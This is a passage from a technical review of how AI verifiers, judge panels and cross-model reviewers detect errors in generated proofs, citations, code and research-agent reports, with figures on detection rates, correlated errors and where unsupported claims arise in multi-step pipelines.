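The verifier's detection and false-alarm rates are unknown because the mathematicians graded only the answers it passed. The counts do set an upper limit on the detection rate. Counting one answer per problem, if the verifier correctly rejected a wrong answer on all 488 problems without a passed answer, it caught 488 of 625 wrong answers, or 78%. If any of those 488 answers were right, the detection rate was lower.

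Because Aletheia retries after a rejection, its verifier may have rejected several drafts of a proof before accepting one, so its detection rate for a single draft could be higher than 78%. But when the generator can't solve a problem, each retry is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong proof. The wrong proofs it accepts are also the ones whose errors it is least able to detect.

Some grades may also be wrong. Most of the initial graders weren't specialists in the relevant area, and they put speed ahead of precision to narrow the pool for a smaller group of experts.

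The verifier still saved a lot of work. The team couldn't have read answers to all 700 problems, and it found 13 useful results among 212, or about one in 16. Five of the 13 appear to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature. Feng and colleagues write that the hardest part was finding out whether a solution had already appeared and whether the problem was stated as intended. A better proof verifier wouldn't have helped with either task.

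### Checking a proof one step at a time

A verifier that reads a whole proof at once can miss a false statement because the argument around it looks rigorous. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tries to prevent this by making the model expand every step.

The system first splits the proof into single deductions and marks each one as open. For each deduction, the model writes a more detailed version that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. It must list what it took from earlier in the proof and from outside, and which routine facts it used. It must also prove each outside theorem or give a precise source for it, and confirm that the theorem's conditions hold. If the detailed version works, the deduction counts as verified.

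To mark a step as flawed, the model must identify a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. It then checks again whether the fault is a real error or a quibble about wording. The system accepts a proof only when it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or if five attempts in a row make no progress.

Sun tested this on 21 proofs that language models had written for FirstProof, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. To get credit for an invalid proof, a method also had to identify a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

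| Method | Detection rate | False-rejection rate | Right verdicts, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 77% | 24% | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 80% | 33% | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 90% | 18% | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, strict steps | 100% | 27% | 18 |

The strict method caught every invalid proof, including one that all the other methods accepted. Reading one sentence at a time gave just as many correct verdicts overall, because the strict method caught one more invalid proof but also rejected one more valid proof. The sample is very small. A method that catches 75% of invalid proofs would catch all of them in a set of ten about 6% of the time.

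The three valid proofs that the strict method rejected each relied on a convention that specialists leave unstated. Two inverted certain diagonal entries of a matrix, which specialists assume are positive but which the problem's condition allows to be zero. The third treated a group as linear, which is standard in that field but doesn't follow from the general definition. A human reviewer could resolve such an objection in a minute, and the author might want to add the missing assumption. A pipeline with no reviewer would withhold the correct proof.

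How strict a verifier should be depends on what happens after a rejection. Rejecting a correct proof matters little if a generator can easily write another, but a journal that wrongly accuses an author of an error does real harm.

Most of these studies have critics judge whole answers, because marking individual steps takes so much work. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 hours of human labour for *Hard2Verify*, which marks the steps in models' answers to recent, open-ended mathematics questions. They tested 29 critics and scoring models on finding the faulty steps. With a few exceptions, the open models did worse than the closed ones. Results from small open verifiers, including many in Zhou and colleagues' study, may therefore understate what the best closed models can do.

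### What newer models change

The clearest improvement is in false alarms. On the main HALLMARK test, GPT-5.4 rejected 23% of genuine references, compared with 41% for GPT-5.1. It also detected fewer fakes, 77% compared with 84%, so part of the change comes from rejecting fewer references overall. But the ratio of detection rate to false-rejection rate, which determines how tools rank on flag precision, rose from 2.0 for GPT-5.1 to 3.4 for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 have ratios between 5 and 6, and both detect more fakes than GPT-5.1.

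Model size still seems to matter. The smaller Qwen3 models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, rejected nearly every reference, genuine or not, and the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the 4-billion one. If one of these models were used as a critic, a person would still have to check almost every reference.

Progress on advanced proofs is less certain. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests models on writing and checking such proofs, found that leading models still miss critical errors when checking them. The models also struggle to write rigorous proofs, especially in doctoral-level mathematics. Models that were better at writing proofs weren't consistently better at checking them, so a developer can't rely on proof-writing scores to choose a verifier.

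Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on all 21 FirstProof proofs when prompted to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. If that result is sound, one prompt to a newer model outperformed the whole step-by-step procedure. But Sun suspects that Gemini's training included online discussion of these problems. This is a reasonable worry, since the proofs and the experts' comments on them had been public for months, though the experiment can't settle it.

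Stronger models than the ones named here are now available, and they will probably score better on the same errors. But a pipeline's detection rate may not rise when its developer upgrades both the verifier and the generator, because the new generator's errors will be harder to find. Most of the fakes in HALLMARK are edits made by software and stay the same from year to year, so the benchmark can show whether verifiers have improved but not whether generators' errors have become harder to detect.

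To measure a pipeline's current detection and false-rejection rates, a developer has to grade a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers from the generator in use. The rejected answers are easy to neglect because nobody was going to read them, but the developer can't calculate either rate without them.

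## Do the stages miss the same errors?

A developer who can't build one very good checker might run several ordinary ones in a row and release only the claims that pass them all. The checker in the earlier example misses 20 of 100 wrong claims. If a second checker also misses a fifth, and its misses are independent of the first one's, four wrong claims get through both. A third such checker leaves about one. But if all three checkers miss the same 20 claims, the second and third remove nothing. Real checkers fall between these two cases, and the value of an extra stage depends largely on how much its misses overlap with those of the earlier stages.

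### Five checks in a row

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the cases in between. Each wrong answer has its own chance, α, of passing a check. For an obvious slip in arithmetic α might be 0.05, and for a subtle gap in a proof it might be 0.9. Let *p*₀ be the share of the generator's answers that are right, and suppose for now that no check ever rejects a right answer. The share of right answers among those that pass *k* checks is then

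reliability = *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀) · E[αᵏ]),

where E[αᵏ] is the average of αᵏ over all the wrong answers. The right answers all pass, so they contribute *p*₀. A wrong answer passes every check with probability αᵏ, so the wrong answers that get through contribute (1 − *p*₀) · E[αᵏ].

If α, the chance that a check lets a wrong answer through, is 0.3 for every wrong answer, two checks let through 0.3², or 9% of them. If instead α is 0 for half the wrong answers and 0.6 for the other half, the average is still 0.3, but two checks let through half of 0.6², or 18%. Whenever α varies between wrong answers, repeated checks catch fewer of them than they would if every answer had the average α.

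In Han's main example, half the answers are right, α averages 0.3, and two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The correlation would be 0 if every wrong answer had the same α, and 1 if each one always passed or always failed. The table shows what happens to the wrong answers in a starting set of 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right.

| Checks | Wrong answers left if independent | Wrong answers left if correlated | Reliability if independent | Reliability if correlated |
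|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 153 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 2 | 49 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0 | 18 | over 99.99% | 98.2% |

A developer who measured one check and assumed that the checks fail independently would expect about two wrong answers to remain after five checks, but 49 would remain. The first check catches 70% of the wrong answers that reach it, the second 49%, the fifth 26% and the tenth 14%. The later checks are no worse than the first, but they catch a smaller share because the earlier ones have already removed the easy errors, leaving the wrong answers most likely to pass. Five more checks would remove fewer than two thirds of the remaining 49, whereas one more independent check would remove 70%.

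### Errors that always pass

Some wrong answers may pass however often a model checks them. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 wrong answers always pass. Unlimited checking can remove the other 900, which leaves 1,000 right answers among 1,100, so reliability can't rise above 91%. In the formula, E[αᵏ] never falls below 0.1.

A better generator raises this ceiling. If 90% of its answers were right and a tenth of its errors still always passed, the ceiling would be 98.9%. Zhou and colleagues found that a stronger generator's errors are harder to detect, so a larger share of them may always pass, and the improvement would probably be smaller in practice.

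In Park and colleagues' experiment with missing steps, five attempts by the same model all failed to notice the same 58% of the missing steps. This looks like a real case of a ceiling, but five attempts can't show whether an error always passes or only nearly always does. Han simulated two sets of errors. A tenth of the errors always passed in the first set, while that tenth passed 97% of the time in the second, so the second had no ceiling. The two sets looked almost identical after five verdicts on each error but differed clearly after fifty. The difference hardly matters for a pipeline with only a few checks, because an error that passes one check 97% of the time gets through five of them 86% of the time.

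### When another check does harm

Real checks also reject some right answers, which can make later checks harmful. In a second example, Han leaves the wrong answers unchanged, but right answers pass a check only two thirds of the time on average, and some are more likely to pass than others.

| Checks | Right answers left, of 1,000 | Wrong answers left, of 1,000 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 300 | 69.0% |
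| 5 | 181 | 49 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 55 | 18 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five checks. By the tenth, most of the remaining wrong answers are ones the verifier nearly always passes. Few right answers pass that consistently, because the verifier sometimes rejects almost any given one. The next ten checks therefore remove about 80% of the remaining right answers and about 65% of the remaining wrong ones.

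Han suggests that retrying avoids this problem, since rejecting a right answer then only causes a delay. That doesn't seem correct, because new drafts from the same generator will pass in the same proportions, as in the earlier example of retries.

Han has tested the theory only on synthetic data, drawn from the kind of distribution the theory assumes. After fitting the model to eight verdicts on each wrong answer, Han predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. This shows that the method can recover a known correlation, but not that real verifiers have a correlation of 0.3 or follow these curves. A developer could measure the correlation for a real pipeline by collecting the generator's own wrong answers and running the verifier twice on each, which is enough to estimate the correlation but not the ceiling.

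### Different models, same mistakes

Using different models for different checks is the obvious way to lower the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

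Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on more wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed on more wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would cause correct answers shared by good models to be marked wrong. Plausible wrong options probably explain more of it, and they are a problem for a pipeline because a verifier that makes the same mistake will approve the wrong answer. For this reason, when the researchers used one model to grade the others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models.

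*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to what a verifier does when it compares a claim with a source. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct.

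To express the overlap as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. With *k* judges and an average correlation of φ between two judges' errors,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Here the correlation between judges (φ) was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this equivalent number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

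A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges, so a pipeline that releases whatever its judges all approve would be far less safe than it would seem if their errors were assumed to be independent.

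Ambiguity can't be the main explanation for the shared errors, though some may be reasonable readings, since people disagree about many of these sentence pairs. On pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes, and on a separate set of questions with definite answers it was worth 2.0. Mixing judges from different companies hardly helped. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined two model families, and Claude and Gemini were the closest. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

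A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same kind of task and got between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes. In smaller panels, the strongest models duplicated each other, and replacing one or two of them with weaker models raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

### Accurate judges and independent judges

The newest models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several groups of judges pick the better of two responses to each of the same 400 prompts.

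| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mistakes in the reference labels could account for part of this. If 3% of the labels were wrong, three nearly perfect judges would all appear to err on those prompts. Hossain and colleagues report that added label errors made little difference for the open models, but those models were wrong so often that a few bad labels would have little effect on the result.

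The table also shows that effective votes are a poor target by themselves, because the panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had the fewest effective votes and the most accurate majority. A judge can be independent just by guessing at random, since its errors are then unrelated to the other judges' errors. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three-model panel was still more accurate. On 300 prompts about safety, where those three models were less reliable, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

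### One model reviewing another

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models check their own and each other's answers, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks. It measured how much accuracy rose when only the answers a verifier accepted were counted, compared with all the generator's answers. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself, larger when it checked another model from its own family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. The gain also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

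This is the best evidence that using a checker from a different model family than the generator itself helps, but ability may explain part of the effect. A strong model's own errors are hard to detect and its answers leave little room for improvement, whereas many of the models it checks from other families are weaker.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tried to make a fair comparison between adding a second model's review and repeating the first model's. Five errors were planted in each of 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude reviewed each piece in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 reviewed it with the same instructions. Together, one review by each model matched 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews matched 64 (42.7%).

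However, a single GPT-5.4 review also matched 64, so the mixed pair may have done better only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where the mixed pair could be compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair matched 56.6% of the errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 52.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two models found partly different errors, but they weren't independent. They had 35 errors in common, compared with about 24 expected at their detection rates if their misses were unrelated. A third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only two errors that the other two had missed.

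After auditing the records, Song excluded one run of same-session reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so Song couldn't confirm that a model had produced them. Song also dropped 14 cross-model reviews that had crashed or returned unreadable output. Neither exclusion affects the 56.7% and 42.7% figures, but the remaining Claude reviews can't be checked against raw model output because none survives.

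Two other problems probably favour the mixed pair. The published comparison uses the run with the highest scores. In other combinations of runs, mixed pairs matched as few as 44.7% of the errors, though Claude pairs never matched more than 42.7%. The software that matched findings to errors also looked for Korean keywords, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that run were in English.

The same material only weakly supports the idea that a fresh session makes a model a better critic. In Song (2026), *Cross-Context Review*, a review in a fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, clearly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the same session. But a single review in the original session reached 27.1%, and its difference from the fresh-session review isn't statistically significant.

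### Swapping the writer and the reviewer

The test is cleaner when each model both writes and reviews. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 116 programming problems. The reviewer read a draft program without running it and returned a final version. The table shows how often that version passed the tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
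|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Whether adding a second model from another company helped depended on which model went second. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke five, but GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's and broke 13.

Each model writes once and reviews once across the two mixed pairs, and likewise across the two same-model pairs, so differences in ability should roughly cancel out. The mixed pairs passed 86% of the time on average and the same-model pairs 88%. If using a different model as the reviewer had helped much, the mixed pairs should have been ahead. This is a reason not to choose a reviewer only because it is a different model, though the result may not carry over to factual errors, where two models may know different things. Claude working alone also did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its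 reviewer, at about half the cost.

### Weighting many weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built Weaver, a panel of 33 open verifiers that gives more weight to the more accurate ones. Some are language models prompted to judge, and others are models trained to score answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picked one.

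| Method | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Ten well-rated scoring models, equal weights | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9% |

The difficulty is finding out which verifiers are accurate without a large set of marked answers. Weaver works it out from how often they agree. Suppose verifier A accepts a right answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *a*′, and verifier B does so with probabilities *b* and *b*′. If their errors are unrelated, then

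P(both accept) = *p*₀*ab* + (1 − *p*₀)*a*′*b*′.

Weaver counts the left side from unmarked answers and estimates *p*₀ from a small marked sample, about 1% of the data. With 33 verifiers, one equation for each pair gives 528 equations for 66 unknown probabilities. Weaver finds the values that fit best and uses them to calculate how likely each answer is to be right.

The equation assumes that verifiers make errors independently, but the other studies did not find such independence. Two verifiers that miss the same errors will often agree, and the method can then overestimate their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that gains shrank as they added verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. The results are still good, so the assumption may not need to hold exactly. Choosing among 100 answers also tolerates more scoring error than accepting or rejecting one,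 because the system only has to score at least one right answer above all the wrong ones.

This seems to conflict with Kohli, who found that weighting votes and similar methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The panels may explain the difference. Kohli's nine judges had similar error rates, from 28% to 36%, so weighting their votes could not help much. The success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 points, and much of the benefit may come from giving less weight to the bad ones.

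Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation. A small model with 400 million parameters, trained to imitate the verifiers' combined scores, kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by more than 99.9%.

Other methods try to model the shared errors directly. *CARE* (2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's real quality and influences that several judges share, such as a tendency to score long answers higher. Kohli cites an earlier version that reduced errors in the combined scores by up to 25%. It isn't clear how often such methods are worth the added complexity. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that used 100 labelled examples to choose between plain majority voting and more elaborate rules, including two designed for correlated errors. On eight outside datasets about factual accuracy, it chose plain majority voting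 every time.

### Adding a different kind of evidence

A pipeline can also add a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 programs by reading them, then replaced one vote with the result of running about a fifth of each program's tests. One program counted the *n*-digit numbers that begin or end with 1, using the formula 18 × 10ⁿ⁻² for *n* above 1. The formula is correct, but four of the seven judges rejected it, one of them after a mistaken derivation. The program passed the tests, which reversed the verdict.

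The new vote did not measurably change the number of effective votes. One vote can change the outcome only when the panel splits four to three, which happened for 16% of the programs, so an average over all the programs hides the effect. When the test result replaced a vote on the winning side in those cases, the panel's overall accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%. The test result alone was 87.6% accurate.

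The comparison favours the tests because Shu defined a correct program as one that passes the full set, so running some of them could never reject a correct program. It still shows how much a weak panel can reduce the benefit of a good check. Shu's panel decided by majority vote, whereas the best HALLMARK system used a database lookup to settle every reference it could and asked a model only about the rest.

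## Where unsupported claims enter the chain

Splitting a pipeline's work between components gives each one a narrower job, which should make errors easier to catch. But most components also write new text, and the next component often receives only that text, so each handover is another chance to drop a qualification or attach the wrong source. In the pipeline that checked medical answers against heart-disease guidelines, for instance, the rewriting step introduced new errors.

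Research agents search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. In a typical design, a searcher condenses the pages it finds, a researcher combines the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator, the coordinating agent, assembles the notes into the report.

### Testing each component against its own inputs

The usual measure for such reports is citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. It compares the finished report with the original sources, so it shows how many claims fail but not which component caused the failure. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) instead test each component against the material it received, assuming that material is correct. If the searcher invents a figure and the researcher copies it along with its citation, the searcher fails and the researcher passes.

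For each sentence a component writes, a judge model looks for supporting passages in the component's inputs. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination. If they do, the judge excludes any passages that lack citations. If the remaining passages no longer fully support the sentence, the component has relied on uncited input. The judge then checks the sentence's own citations. A sentence with none is uncited output, and one that cites only some of the sources it needs has insufficient citations.

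Suppose the notes cite one trial showing that a drug reduced deaths by 12% and another showing that it didn't shorten hospital stays. A report sentence that gives both findings but cites only the first trial has insufficient citations. It is accurate and needs only the second citation. If the sentence gives the reduction in deaths as 20%, it is wrong and counts as a hallucination.

People who labelled 50 sentences by hand agreed with the method's verdict 76% of the time, so its error rates are approximate.

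### Errors in three research agents

Hirsch and colleagues tested three leading open-source systems (Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit) on 20 research tasks. The table shows the share of sampled outputs that contained an error.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of all pages from a search | 62.0% | – | – |
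| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Components that handled one page made few errors, and most of those that merged several pages made many. Model strength doesn't explain the difference in MS-Agent, where GPT-5 nano wrote the nearly faultless summaries and the larger GPT-5 mini wrote the chapters. Merging is partly harder by definition, since a component with only one source can't confuse it with another. But 79% of the AI-Q researcher's errors were hallucinations rather than misplaced citations, and more than half of the sentences in its notes went beyond what its inputs supported.

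Model strength seems to matter for the orchestrators. AI-Q and MS-Agent use their strongest models as orchestrators, where hallucinations made up 31% of AI-Q's errors and none of MS-Agent's. TrajectoryKit uses one small open model throughout, and most of its errors at every stage were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues didn't swap the models between roles, so this explanation is untested.

Later components leave out some of an earlier component's text, so many of its errors never reach the reader. Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors that appeared in the final reports. They started each trace at the orchestrator and worked backwards until they reached a component that failed its own test. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors arose at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher. The orchestrator accounted for 52.6% of the errors in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit.

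AI-Q's orchestrator accounts for a surprising number of errors, given that its researcher fails more than twice as often. The orchestrator may leave out much of the researcher's bad material, but the tracing procedure probably contributes too, because it stops at the first failure it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method counts the error against the orchestrator, even though the claim would still be unsupported with the citation restored.

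Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, or roughly 13% of the claims that needed a citation. Most of the other errors had some support in the orchestrator's inputs but lacked proper citations. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to its own internal notes instead of web pages, which a constraint check could easily catch. TrajectoryKit's errors were more serious, because its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Its reports still scored competitively with MS-Agent's on overall quality, so that measure evidently doesn't penalise such errors much.

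### Two small changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q separately. The first gave the orchestrator passages copied from the pages the researcher cited, instead of the researcher's notes. The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without citations.

Over 50 tasks, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the copied passages and to 69.6% with the instruction. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims, rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the passages and to 91.0% with the instruction. Quality scores hardly moved, so neither change seems to have made the reports noticeably worse. The recall gains of about five points are uncertain because the standard errors on the recall figures are between three and four points. If the recall gain from the copied passages is real, it came from removing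 a handover, since the orchestrator read the sources directly instead of another model's account of them.

### Checking before the next component writes

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied what happens to an error after it enters the chain. They built a four-component pipeline in which a researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into prose, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency without seeing the filings.

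In one illustration, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the report because it is internally consistent. By then a checker would have to question the percentage and the explanation as well as the original figure.

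Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output across 140 questions. Without access to the filings, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. In a separate experiment, they compared three arrangements of a constraint check that matched numbers against known correct values.

| | No check | One check at the end | Same check after every handover |
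|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but their experiment changed both when the check ran and whether a later component could act on its findings. The checks at the handovers passed corrections to the next component, whereas no component ran after the end check to correct the errors it detected. The end check therefore couldn't have lowered the survival rate, so the 2.3-point difference presumably reflects variation between runs. A fairer comparison would let the end check withhold the report or send it back.

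They also argue that nearly 90% of errors are unrecoverable by the time of the last handover, because the third check flagged only 10.7%. That figure appears to be a share of all 346 planted errors, but only 24.6% of those were still present at that point, so the third check may have flagged over 40% of the errors that remained. In the first experiment, a similar check still flagged 67.1% of the planted errors in the final report, so a final check that could act on what it flagged might have removed many of them.

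The first handover check flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, and all three checks together flagged 76.9%. Every planted error was already there when the first check ran, so these figures don't justify relying on an early check alone. An early check can't catch errors that later components add, and Hirsch and colleagues traced most of the errors in final reports to components near the end. A pipeline probably needs checks both early and late.

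The checks were almost perfect, with one false alarm in 266 interventions, because they were given the correct values to compare against. A real pipeline would have to find each number in the filings. Even with the correct value supplied, the next component failed to use it in 87 of the 266 cases, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality score to these gaps. The score measured only internal consistency, so a report that used a wrong figure consistently could still score well.

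*PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) tested early checking without known correct values. Its research agent splits a question into smaller ones, and a verifier compares each answer with its cited evidence before the agent builds on it. One question asks for the age of the US president's wife at the signing of the Camp David Accords. If the agent settles on Ronald Reagan instead of Jimmy Carter, it can find the correct birth date for Reagan's wife, do the arithmetic correctly and still give the wrong age. The verifier can prevent this by checking who was president at the signing.

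On 150 hard search questions, the full system's accuracy was 16 points higher than that of a version without the verifier and the evidence checks. The full system could also try again up to five times after a rejection, so some of the gain may come from extra searching. The rejections did prompt changes, though. In 77 of the 101 cases where the verifier accepted a response after rejecting an earlier attempt, the accepted response had a new answer or new sources.

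### Citation support in commercial agents

In two 2026 audits of commercial models and products, sources supported between about 40% and 86% of the claims that cited them. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models a web search tool and a set of research questions. They tested whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. The table shows four of the models.

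| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

About half of the claims from three of these models are unsupported, but a reader who clicks a few links and glances at the pages will usually find nothing wrong.

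Support also fell as the models searched more. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 79% with at most two tool calls to 17% with up to 150, and Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models are overloaded with material, which would fit the high error rates of components that merge many pages. The starting figures are probably rough, since a report based on two calls has few citations. The software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so some failures may be claims that the citation was not meant to cover.

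*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2025 versions of AI companies' own research products on reports about listed companies. The cited sources supported 86% of the claims from OpenAI's agent, 76% from Perplexity's, 70% from Gemini's and 53% from Grok's. When the researchers asked for a different report format, Gemini's figure fell to 45%. Most of that drop came from links to generic, changing or inaccessible pages, which made the claims impossible to check but didn't show them to be wrong.

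According to one report in the study, the UK's competition regulator accepted commitments from Amazon and closed its investigation in February 2024. The report cited the regulator's case page on the government website. The link works, and the page confirms the commitments and the closure, but its timetable gives the closing date as 3 November. The citation would pass a link check and a topic check, and a verifier would catch the error only by comparing the dates.

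The opposite mismatch also occurred. Another report correctly said that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding, but the page it cited didn't mention the number of shares. A citation check should reject that claim, even though only the citation needs correcting.

Ordinary chatbots with web search also make unsupported claims. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran the companies' models on a common set of prompts. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages the system had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in anything retrieved. A judge model rated these claims less factual than those with a supporting citation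 (2.84 compared with 3.47 out of 5 for ChatGPT). Missing support is therefore some evidence that a claim is wrong.

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Citation recall counts a missing citation as a failure, while Onweller and colleagues and Haque and colleagues examine only claims that have a citation. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes an audit of 98,020 atomic claims that found insufficient support for only about 11%. Results also depend on how an audit treats cited pages it can't open. Rao and colleagues showed that some such pages never existed.

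### Supported claims that mislead

Some evaluations now judge support and truth separately. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, the judge is instructed to give one verdict on whether the original citation supports a claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. Additional sources can change only the second verdict. The claim about Amazon's shares would fail only the citation check, whereas a faithful quotation from a mistaken source would pass that check but fail the factual one.

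Accuracy scores can hide the same difference. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining facts from several sources, Turali and colleagues found that an agent called HyMem answered 70.8% of questions correctly, but gave answers that were both correct and recoverable from its saved evidence for only 36.7%. The model may have known many of the other correct answers from training, though the measure also depends on the form in which each agent saves evidence.

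The problem is harder when every cited fact is accurate but the conclusion is too strong. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) gives the example of a report which concluded that one approach to generating images was more promising than another. A paper cited in the report showed that people preferred images from the model Emu3, which uses the first approach, to those from SDXL, which uses the second, but it also showed that Emu3 scored lower on a standard benchmark. A verifier could confirm the human preference without noticing the benchmark result.

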